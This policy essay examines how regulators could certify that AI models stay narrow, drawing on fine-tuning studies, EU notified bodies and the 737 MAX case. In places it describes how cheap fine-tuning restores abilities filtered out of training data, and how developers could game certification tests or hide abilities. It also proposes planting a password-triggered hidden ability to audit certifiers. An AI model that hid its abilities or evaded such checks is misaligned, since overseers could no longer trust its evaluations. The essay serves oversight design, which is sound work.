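That is about 0.02% of the original training compute. The allowance of one third would be 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2,000 times as much, and reaching it would take about 600 billion tokens. It is more than three times the 10²³ FLOP at which the Commission starts to regard a language model as general-purpose. Someone could therefore use more compute to broaden the model than it takes to build a general-purpose one, and still be within the allowance.

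MIRI's treaty wouldn't catch the fine-tuning run either. The run uses less than a fiftieth of the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring begins, and less than a five-hundredth of the separate limit on further training. Scher and colleagues would also ban clusters of more than sixteen H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips, which would still be allowed, could do the run in about nine hours at their usual speed in practice, for a little under $600 in rental fees.

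A limit on computation also misses changes that involve little or no training. The Commission mentions merging, which combines the weights of two models into one and takes almost no computation. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an old one and leaves the original file unchanged.

A certifier could ignore 300 million tokens of training if they could only improve abilities that the model already had.

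### How easily training restores a missing ability

Researchers have tested this by leaving a subject out of a model's training data, confirming that the model is bad at it, and then measuring how much further training brings the ability back. Most of the work concerns biology, because developers of open models already leave out some data on viruses to make misuse harder.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents related to dangerous biology, which made up 8 to 9% of the total under their strictest filter. The filtered models did poorly on questions about that subject but roughly matched the unfiltered model on everything else.

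The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning on relevant text. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the comparison safeguards.

This is the best evidence so far that an ability can be durably absent from a model, and it supports certifying models by their training data. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models had originally processed. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run would cost only around $50 for someone who already had suitable text. The filter still makes the ability much harder to restore than the alternatives do.

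The filtered models could also use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. Adding a search tool, like connecting two models, involves no training, so no rule about modifying models would apply to it.

Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on protein models, which are closer to what a narrow-AI exemption would cover. They trained versions of ESM-2, a predecessor of ESM3, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. The exclusion made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, with bigger losses in larger models, but hardly changed their performance on other proteins.

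Further training on the missing proteins then reversed almost all of the loss. For the largest model, this took 1.4 × 10¹⁹ to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would cost less than $80. The compute needed rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. However, none of the models needed more than about 1.4 billion tokens, and training the largest ESM3 on that many would take roughly 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a twelfth of MIRI's monitoring threshold.

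| Further training | Computation (FLOP) | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ESM3 on 300 million tokens (hypothetical) | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.02% |
| Longest fine-tuning by O'Brien and colleagues | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.05% |
| Restoring the largest model of Maiwald and colleagues | Up to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.4% |
| The EU's indicator for a significant change | Varies | 33% |

The evidence on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, is less complete. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues report that Black and colleagues, in a 2025 study, improved some of the missing abilities by fine-tuning the model on such genomes. Nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it isn't known how much of the loss the fine-tuning recovered.

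These results are limited because Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used one design, which is weaker on viruses than some others. They measured predictions about proteins, which is very different from measuring danger. They also left out the cost of finding the data, which is small for proteins because most protein data is public.

The gap is larger for narrowness, because in every one of these experiments the model learned more of something it already knew. A protein model was trained on other proteins, and a language model was trained on text about another branch of biology. Nobody in these studies trained a protein model to write English or computer code, which would probably take far more training because so little of what it had already learned would help. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this within biology. When they removed only some families of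 viruses, the model became worse mainly at those families, which suggests that it could not infer them from the rest.

A certifier could therefore treat two claims differently. The claim that a protein model has no knowledge of a particular group of proteins is fragile, since a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning might overturn it. The claim that it can't hold a conversation is probably harder to overturn. If teaching the protein model English takes as much computation as training a new language model of the same quality, then starting from the certified model saves no computation, and the limits on training can cover this case. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison, and a certifier would need the result before deciding how much fine-tuning to permit.

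### Withdrawing a certificate

All three regimes allow for assessors' mistakes and have ways to deal with products already in use. A device company that finds a serious fault usually repairs or collects the devices itself and informs the FDA. The agency can order a recall if a device will probably cause serious injury or death. In the EU, a notified body can restrict, suspend or withdraw a certificate, and national authorities can take the product off the market.

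Aviation has the strictest system. If the FAA finds that an aircraft has an unsafe condition and that others of the same design are likely to have it too, it issues an airworthiness directive, which might require an inspection, a new part or a lower weight limit. Nobody may legally fly an affected aircraft that doesn't comply. The system works because each aircraft has a registered owner and a maintenance record, and needs a mechanic's signature to stay in service.

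These systems rely heavily on accidents and complaints to reveal faults. A model that is broader than its certificate allows may cause neither, and people who discover its extra abilities may welcome them. A certifier would therefore have to look for those abilities itself. It could keep a copy of each certified model and retest it when better methods appear, which no aviation authority could do with airliners. It would then have to protect a large collection of models from theft.

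When retesting finds a problem, the remedy depends on where the weights are. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off for everyone within minutes, a far better remedy than a recall of hip implants. If the weights are public, withdrawal is much less effective. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which O'Brien and colleagues quote, says that for downloadable models "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

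If the certificate were withdrawn, large hosting sites would delete the model, and companies would stop building it into products because they could be sued or fined. That might be enough for a model whose only fault is that it can do slightly more than its certificate allows. But people who want the model for the abilities that led to the withdrawal could keep their copies and share them privately. A certificate for published weights is therefore permanent in practice, so the certifier should demand much stronger evidence before issuing one.

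### Four ways to keep a certificate meaningful

The simplest safeguard is to keep the model on approved servers, a kind of confinement suggested by aviation's restricted category. The host could run the certifier's tests after each change and stop serving the model if it failed. The host would also have to count fine-tuning by customers as a change, since many hosts let customers train their own versions without access to the weights.

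Many scientists would object, with good reason, because developers of biological models usually publish the weights, and other laboratories depend on inspecting and adapting them. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it may be necessary to control either the models or the dangerous data. They found that models need data on the particular viruses, which makes controlling the data look feasible. Data controls might protect against a few specific abilities, but they wouldn't keep a model narrow, because the text and code that would make it broader are widely available online.

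A certifier could also tie each certificate to a hash of the weights. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard procedure computes from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different string. Anyone could then check whether a file is the one the certifier tested, without arguing about whether a change was minor. The hash would also make it harder for a developer to get one model approved and release another, a form of cheating that *Certified Safe* describes.

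The hash would be too sensitive for some purposes. Developers often store weights at lower precision so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, which changes the hash but barely affects what the model can do. Each such version would need its own entry in a register, perhaps after a short test. A hash can prove that an altered copy has no certificate, but it can't prevent the alteration, and the proof is useful only if someone checks which file is running. Inspectors could do this in a large data centre but not on a private computer.

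Developers who update their models regularly would need a more flexible arrangement, and change plans like the FDA's are the obvious choice. The developer of a driving model might get approval to retrain it every month on new footage from its cars, using no text and no more than a fixed amount of computation. After each update, the developer would run the agreed tests, compare the scores with those of the original certified model and register the new hash. If any score on a non-driving test exceeded its ceiling, the developer would go back to the previous version and report the result.

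Checking the data alone wouldn't be enough. In one experiment, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had already allowed. Its predictions about mutations in viral proteins still improved, closing 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33% on another. An update that looks harmless can therefore restore part of a missing ability, and only testing the model afterwards would reveal it.

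Finally, certificates could expire. Type certificates normally don't, but under the AI Act a notified body's certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. A narrowness certificate would need a shorter life because further training keeps getting cheaper. Suppose the certifier shows that a model stays narrow under ten times as much fine-tuning as a misuser could plausibly afford. If the computation needed for a given result falls threefold each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the margin will be gone after

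log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

The estimate comes from training models from scratch and may not hold for fine-tuning, so this figure is only a rough guide to how often a certifier should retest. The figure also applies only to models the developer still controls, because the owner of a downloaded copy can ignore the expiry date. A certifier that allows a model to be published therefore has to choose a margin large enough for as long as the halt might last. At the same rate, a ten-year halt would require a margin of about 59,000.

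## EU notified bodies and the makers who pay them

The EU gives notified bodies much of the testing on which a certificate and its safety margin depend. Most of these bodies are private companies that compete for manufacturers' business. This spares governments from hiring thousands of specialists, but a body that fails too many products may lose clients. After a French company sold fraudulent breast implants under a valid certificate, the EU tightened its rules for medical devices. It is now setting up a similar system for AI.

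### From designation to certificate

A testing company that wants to assess medical devices applies to the responsible authority in its own country. The authority examines the company's staff, finances and procedures, together with experts from the European Commission and other member states. If the company passes, the authority designates it for particular types of device and notifies the Commission, which is how notified bodies got their name. Each body has a four-digit number, which manufacturers print beside the CE mark on products it has assessed. (The CE mark declares that a product meets EU rules.)

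The company with the melanoma software could then hire any body designated for that type of device, in any member state. It signs a contract and pays the body's fees. It may not apply to two bodies at once, and it must disclose any earlier application that it withdrew or that a body refused. These rules make it harder to shop around after a failure, but the company can still ask several bodies about prices and timetables before it applies.

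The notified body audits the company's quality management system, which covers how it designs products, buys materials, runs tests and handles complaints. It also reviews the technical file, the evidence that the device meets the legal requirements. It reviews the file for every class III device, but only a sample of files for many devices in the middle classes, so a certificate can cover products whose files nobody outside the company has read. Sampling would be unwise when certifying that AI models are narrow, because two models from the same developer can differ completely in what they learned.

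If the evidence is good enough, the body issues a certificate that lasts up to five years and is valid throughout the EU. It audits the company again at least once a year. The national authority supervises the body by inspecting its offices and reviewing a sample of its files, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation.

Other EU product laws work in much the same way. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a common template from 2008 with eight procedures, lettered A to H, that differ in how much they involve an outside assessor. Medical device law has its own procedures instead. All four researchers help to run this system, because they work for Germany's national accreditation body, which assesses and monitors private testing companies.

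A treaty on AI might well copy the single certificate, because a laboratory in one country could then use a model certified in another without a second assessment. But every member country would be relying on the least careful certifier in the group.

### The independence rules

Annex VII of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the medical device law, requires a notified body to be independent of the manufacturer. The body can't advise clients on designing or marketing the devices it assesses, and the pay of its managers and assessors can't depend on the results. The annex also requires bodies to rotate the members of assessment teams "at appropriate intervals", but sets no maximum interval.

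Assessors often come from the industry, because few other people have the necessary experience. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers on Annex VII that assessors generally have to wait three years before assessing a former employer. They can never assess a device they directly helped design or manufacture.

The AI Act's rules are less specific. *Article 31*, as published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires notified bodies to be independent of the developer, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It has no rule on assessors' pay or rotation.

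| Subject | Medical devices, Annex VII | AI Act, Article 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Barred for the devices concerned | Barred if it might conflict with independence |
| Assessors' pay | Can't depend on results | No rule |
| Former employers | Three-year wait, as a general rule | No fixed period |
| Rotation of assessors | "At appropriate intervals" | No rule |

A body that assesses AI in medical devices has to follow both sets of rules, while one that assesses only facial recognition, for example, would have to follow only the weaker set.

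Neither set deals with the body's own income. An assessor on a fixed salary gains nothing directly by passing a product, but the assessor's employer may gain a client for the next ten years. Jacobs and colleagues note that legal scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to developers. Experiments with other kinds of auditor suggest that how auditors are paid affects what they report.

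The rule on consultancy would also need to be stricter for certifying that a model is narrow. The European Commission lets notified bodies exchange technical information and regulatory guidance with a manufacturer that has applied to them. This helps with ordinary products, because a manufacturer that learns why its device failed can make it safer. But a developer that learns which coding test its model did too well on could train the model to fail that test and leave the rest of its coding ability intact. A certifier could report the subject in which a model did too well but keep the questions secret, and use different ones next time.

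### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, sold silicone breast implants around the world. In 1997 it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system and reviewed the design file, which specified a medical-grade gel from the supplier NuSil. PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel it made from industrial silicone.

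TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. PIP's staff used the warning to hide the industrial ingredients and the records of them. The auditors never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. They might have discovered the fraud by analysing the gel in a few implants from the warehouse, or by comparing the amount of NuSil gel that PIP bought with the number of implants it sold.

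Surgeons in France eventually reported an unusual number of ruptures. In March 2010, the French regulator inspected the factory, found evidence of the unapproved gel, and took the implants off the market. By then, between 300,000 and 400,000 women had received PIP implants, about 30,000 of them in France.

In December 2011 the French government advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution. A scientific committee advising the European Commission later concluded that PIP implants ruptured more often than others but found no convincing medical case for removing intact ones. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud in 2013.

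PIP had gone bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland, which maintained that PIP had deceived it too. One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German who had received her implants in 2008. In her case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the old medical device directive had required of a notified body.

In February 2017, the EU court ruled in case C-219/15 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records. But if a body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also ruled that notified bodies were involved to protect patients, but it left the conditions for compensation to national law. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim a few months later.

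French courts took longer and disagreed. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that ruling in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. The case then went to the Paris Court of Appeal, which found in 2021 that the company had been negligent. In a separate case in 2017, the Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €60 million to 20,000 women, or €3,000 each.

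The FDA, which doesn't depend on manufacturers choosing it, inspected the same factory in 2000 because PIP wanted to sell saline implants in the United States. It found serious manufacturing problems and sent the company a warning letter. The comparison is only suggestive, because the product and the fault were different. The case doesn't prove that a body paid by someone else would have caught PIP, since a determined fraudster can also deceive a government inspector who announces every visit.

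For a narrowness certifier, the more important problem is that TÜV Rheinland assessed documents about a product that PIP wasn't making. A developer could similarly submit the training records of a protein model and release a model that had also learned from text. A register of hashes would expose a swapped file but not false training records, which the certifier would partly rely on to decide what to test for.

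The AI equivalent of counting PIP's gel purchases would be to compare the declared training run with how the chips were used. If a developer reports a run that should take a week but the data centre's logs show the chips running for three, the certifier should ask what they were used for in the other two. The explanation may be innocent, since failed experiments are common, but those would leave records too.

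Lawmakers would also need to settle the certifier's duties and liability before anything went wrong. French courts took eight years to get from the first finding of liability to the one in Paris, and the women at least had injuries and expenses that a court could value. If a model with a false certificate caused a catastrophe, damages would probably exceed any testing company's assets and insurance.

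### A fictitious hip implant

In 2012 journalists from the medical journal *BMJ* and the British newspaper the *Daily Telegraph* tested notified bodies by posing as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer that wanted to sell an artificial hip in Europe. Neither the company nor the hip existed. Their file described a large metal-on-metal implant resembling one that the manufacturer DePuy had recalled in 2010, after too many patients needed further surgery.

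The reporters approached several bodies, and one in the Czech Republic indicated that it was willing to approve the design. Staff at another said their organization was on the side of manufacturers, not patients.

The PIP auditors had missed a fraud that the company worked to conceal, but the hip's defects were in its file. A certificate from any one body lets a product be sold throughout the EU, so the reporters needed to find only one body that would overlook the defects. They did not measure how common such bodies were, and they chose which ones to approach, but a real company with a bad product could have approached the same ones.

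A government could use the method to check the bodies that certify AI models as narrow. It could train a protein model that also writes computer code when given a particular password, and submit the model under a false name. Since the government would know what it had hidden, it could measure how often each certifier found it. It would learn more this way than from inspecting the certifier's paperwork, as long as the planted abilities resembled those that real developers would want to hide.

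### Stricter rules and longer queues

In response to the PIP scandal, the Commission recommended in 2013 that notified bodies make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every three years. It also issued binding rules on how countries designate and supervise the bodies. In those rules, the Commission acknowledged that the designating authorities may lack the product knowledge needed to judge a body's work. It told the designating authorities to consult the authorities that oversee the devices themselves, and arranged for experts from other countries to join the assessments.

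The 2017 regulation made unannounced audits compulsory, but only once every five years. Auditors must test samples of the product or the manufacturing process against the technical file. For class III devices they also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of essential materials match the number of finished devices, a comparison that might have exposed PIP.

The 2017 regulation required every existing notified body to apply for a new designation. About 80 bodies could assess medical devices in the early 2010s, but about 20 had the new designation when the regulation began to apply in May 2021, and about 50 had it by 2025. Some of those that left were probably weak, so the drop was partly what the EU wanted. But the remaining bodies had to reassess most devices on the market under stricter rules, and a certificate commonly took more than a year. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline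 for older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class.

The newest rules are about the delays. They entered into force on May 25, 2026, according to *Annex VII* (2026), a timeline from BSI, a British standards and certification company whose Dutch arm is a notified body. New duties on quotations and timelines apply from February 2027. From May 2027, notified bodies must monitor how long assessments take and what they cost, and from April 2028 they must report performance figures every year.

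The device law reform that the Commission proposed in December 2025 would also base the supervision of manufacturers more on risk. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that a trade group wants notified bodies to have access to Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices, so that they can supervise manufacturers this way. After a vote in the European Parliament's health committee, the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, warned that fewer independent checks could put patients at risk. The warning may be right, but the association's members sell those checks and would lose business if the reform passed.

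The EU could extend its deadlines because most of the older devices had been in use for years and patients needed them. An AI certifier should expect similar queues. This is another reason to treat every model as general until its developer shows otherwise, because if developers could use their models while they waited, a long queue would in effect exempt them.

### The AI Act's missing standards and assessors

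The AI Act uses notified bodies only for some of the systems it calls high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues explain that developers of AI for hiring, education or law enforcement generally assess their own systems. Developers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can do the same if they fully apply harmonised standards, which European organisations write at the Commission's request. If suitable standards don't exist, a notified body has to assess the system. AI inside a medical device, lift or similar product goes through the assessment for that product.

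In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as biometrics and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The regulation's recitals give the lack of standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons for the delay.

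The standards are very late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, then by August 2025. Only one harmonised standard, on quality management systems, had come out by October 2026, according to that month's update of the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

No notified body appears to have been designated under the AI Act yet, partly because countries have been slow to appoint the authorities that would designate them. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most countries were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline. Team-NB, an association of medical device notified bodies, expects the designation procedures to begin in early 2027 at the earliest. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the medical devices that contain AI, and Team-NB predicts bottlenecks. Its members would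 benefit from quick and simple designation, but the experience with medical devices supports their prediction.

The European Parliament and Council tried to speed up designation by letting a company apply once for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, if the product law provides for a single application. Existing notified bodies for products can also assess the AI in those products without a new designation if their national authority has already checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for the AI designation by January 28, 2028. According to the recitals, this power lasts 18 months, in which case it would end about six months before the duties for medical devices begin.

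BSI (2026) questioned how the shortcut would work when the Commission first proposed it. An authority that approved a body's staff to assess medical devices did not check whether they understood AI, because the Act didn't exist yet. BSI still wanted existing bodies to have their current designation extended to AI, which would benefit BSI itself. The same gap would exist if a government assigned narrowness certification to companies that test cars or medical scanners. They know how to run an audit, but few would know how to look for a hidden ability in a neural network.

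BSI also objected to a proposal that would have stopped notified bodies from testing the data behind AI in regulated products. The final regulation keeps those tests. Under Annex VII of the AI Act, a notified body can have full access to the training and test data, and must run its own tests if the developer's are unsatisfactory. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only if it has tried all other reasonable ways to check compliance. A certifier of narrowness would need access to the model from the start, because documents and training data can't show everything the model learned.

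The 2026 regulation also changes who hires the assessor in some cases. If the same company builds a general-purpose model and a high-risk system on top of it, the AI Office is usually responsible for any outside assessment the system needs. AI in products such as medical devices is excluded, so for now the rule probably applies mostly to biometric systems. The Commission must pass the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The developer pays the body directly, but the Commission can end the arrangement immediately if the body does the work badly.

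This appears to mean that the developer pays for the assessment but doesn't choose the assessor. A body could then fail a system without worrying that the developer would take its next system to another body, although it might still want to please the Commission. BSI, which has an interest in being selected, complained that the proposal had no criteria for selecting bodies, and the article still has none. The AI Office has not yet needed the procedure, because the duties it is meant to check don't start until December 2027.

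### No requirement to certify against

The requirements that notified bodies will check for high-risk AI include data quality, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. None of them limits how many kinds of task a system can do. A developer could ask a notified body to certify that its model is narrow, but the body would have no legal requirement to test the model against and no standard explaining how to test it.

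The closest thing in the 2026 regulation to certifying that a model is narrow is a list of codes in Annex XIV. National authorities will use these codes to specify what each notified body is competent to assess. One group covers machine learning that is neither generative nor general-purpose, with separate codes for structured data, signals and audio, text, and images and video. Another code covers generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models.

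The melanoma classifier would go under images and video. The insulin app UpDoc would presumably go under generative AI because it contains a language model. A product built on the protein model ESM3 presumably would too. The codes therefore group narrow and broad generative models together. This is reasonable for deciding which experts a body needs to employ, but it doesn't show how much a model can do.

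EU lawmakers have shown they can write a rule about a specific ability. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers any system for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", unless the developer has put adequate safeguards in place.

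Part of this wording would be useful in a narrowness requirement, because it applies whatever the developer intended and, unlike Aguirre's definition of a narrow system, takes some account of what other people could do to the system. But the regulation doesn't define a significant modification, so it's unclear whether a few hundred dollars' worth of fine-tuning would count as one. A narrowness requirement would have to drop the exception for safeguards, because a filter doesn't make a model narrow. It would also have to cover every ability outside the model's field, whereas the ban names the material that a system must not produce.

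Even with a legal requirement, assessors would need a standard to apply it consistently. The first AI standard took more than three years from the Commission's request, even though it covered quality management, a subject on which standards bodies have decades of experience. The European Parliament notes that the Commission has not requested a standard for general-purpose models. The Commission refers developers to a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard.

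A notified body could use the quality management standard to check that a developer has a procedure for testing whether its models are narrow. This check would not show whether the procedure works, and PIP's quality system had passed audits for years.

The AI Act Service Desk's text also requires notified bodies to take part in the standards organisations, be represented there, or at least keep up with the relevant standards. They would be valuable in writing a narrowness standard because they would know which tests are practical, but they would also have a commercial interest in tests that they could sell in large numbers and that most clients would pass. A government that wanted a halt to begin within months could not wait for the standards process and would probably have to write the first version of the test itself.

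## Aviation testing delegated to the manufacturer

A company that uses a notified body pays its assessors, but an aircraft maker in the United States employs many of them. Under an arrangement called delegation, the FAA authorizes some of the maker's engineers to check its designs on the government's behalf. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, several investigations examined how well delegation had worked.

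### More work than the FAA can do

Congress first allowed delegation in the 1920s. Current law lets the FAA delegate both the testing needed for a certificate and the issuing of the certificate to a qualified private person.

After the crashes, the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities to review how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes delegation as common among aviation authorities because it gives them a pool of expertise. The engineers who know a new flight-control system best usually work for the company that designed it.

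The FAA also has too few people to do the work itself. Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people, roughly as many as the FAA's whole certification service. The FAA office that oversaw the unit had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and also had to check whatever the FAA had not delegated. It assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's airliner programs, and some of them were new engineers with little certification experience.

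### What Boeing's unit may approve

A company needs an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) to run a unit that does delegated work for the FAA. Boeing has had an ODA since 2009. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, completed in 2024, explains the rules. Boeing hires and pays the unit members who do this work, but when they act for the FAA they are legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it. Boeing must give them enough authority, protect them from interference and make sure their other duties don't conflict with this work.

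Suppose Boeing's designers calculate that a bracket is strong enough to meet a rule. If the FAA has delegated that finding, a unit member reviews the calculation and approves it on the agency's behalf. Otherwise, the FAA's own engineers decide. Unit members can also issue some certificates, including airworthiness certificates for new aircraft.

The FAA still sets the certification basis, decides what to delegate and supervises the unit. For the MAX, it delegated individual findings and also initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the company's plans for proving compliance. It delegated more as the project went on. JATR did not find this to be a widespread practice at other companies.

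### How MCAS grew

Boeing applied in January 2012 to amend the 737's 1967 type certificate, according to the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG, 2020). The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, which affected its stability. In some high-speed turns, it risked failing the FAA's handling requirements.

Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle at which the wings met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

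The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes an early warning. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance for test flights allowed one second to notice a fault and three to react, and Boeing assumed that airline pilots would be as quick. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so four seconds would allow

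0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

of movement, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. A pilot who took ten seconds would give it time to move more than twice as far. JATR could find no studies to support the FAA's figures, and some research showed that pilots take much longer.

In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system that adjusted the stabilizer. According to the minutes, they feared that presenting it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". A unit member concurred.

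Boeing's hazard assessment rated the loss of MCAS as a "minor" failure. It rated another MCAS failure as "hazardous", one level below catastrophic, which meant that its probability could be no more than 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. Boeing met this limit partly by counting a probability of 10⁻³ that the aircraft would be in the relevant range of flight conditions. The system itself then needed a failure probability of only

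10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴.

JATR thought this was a misuse of the 10⁻³ figure, which FAA guidance provided for choosing flight tests.

In 2015, a unit member asked whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS. Boeing kept the single-sensor design. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Boeing had designed the software for rare high-speed turns, but it could now act in far more common flight conditions.

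Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The House Transportation Committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

After the redesign, Boeing should have reassessed the hazards and told the FAA. JATR found that Boeing did not consistently update the hazard assessment, and that the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment never described the expansion to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. The important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents. The description of MCAS was also scattered across several files because Boeing had revised the paperwork for the previous 737.

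Courthouse News, reporting on the inspector general's timeline, says that government staff involved in flight testing learned of the changes, but the engineers responsible for certification did not. The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review but later delegated that review too. It certified the MAX in March 2017.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft a day earlier, but it landed safely because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer. On March 10, 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

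### Was delegation to blame?

Defenders of delegation point to aviation's safety record. In the five years before JATR reported, the world's airlines averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. JATR concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA is adequately involved and supervises it well. DOT OIG found in a 2021 audit that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. Two senior House Republicans drew a similar conclusion from the inspector general's earlier timeline. They said in a statement published by the transport trade journal AJOT that the mistake lay in certain assumptions that the FAA and Boeing now had to re-evaluate.

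The safety record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, but not how much delegation contributed, because pilots, air traffic control and better engines also improved safety. Most aviation authorities delegate, so there is no obvious group of countries without delegation to compare against.

The House committee's staff put more of the blame on delegation. They cite a 2016 internal Boeing survey, supplied by a whistleblower, in which 39% of the unit members who responded perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The staff also documented four instances in which unit members failed to represent the FAA's interests. In one, four members knew about the ten-second simulator test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Not all of these instances broke the rules, since Boeing wasn't required to share the simulator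 result.

The committee's Republicans called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But JATR also saw signs of pressure, and DOT OIG concluded that Boeing's process and structure did not make unit members independent enough.

The main disagreement is whether the FAA would have caught the problem if it had kept the work. An FAA engineer reading the same documents would still have found nothing about the low-speed version of MCAS. But an engineer who had followed the project closely might have asked why flight testers were trying out a new version. JATR believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, and that a full description of MCAS would have prompted the agency to examine Boeing's unusual use of the stabilizer.

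Poor information and delegation are hard to separate in this case. Unit members were supposed to observe Boeing's work for the FAA, but the company's procedures made it hard for them to talk to the agency. Members had to try to resolve difficulties within the unit first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and then had to summarize the conversation for the unit.

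Government employees were under pressure too. The House committee cites a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in which 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much, and 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason that colleagues didn't report safety problems. The committee also found that FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor, including on lightning protection for the 787. Bringing the delegated work back into the agency would not have solved that problem.

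### The 2020 law and the return of Boeing's powers

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned MCAS and the agency consulted an independent board of specialists. A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act kept delegation but required makers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA a say in who becomes a unit member. It also allowed larger fines for putting undue pressure on unit members. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases involving such pressure. That is small for a company that sells airliners, so fines would need to be much larger to deter it.

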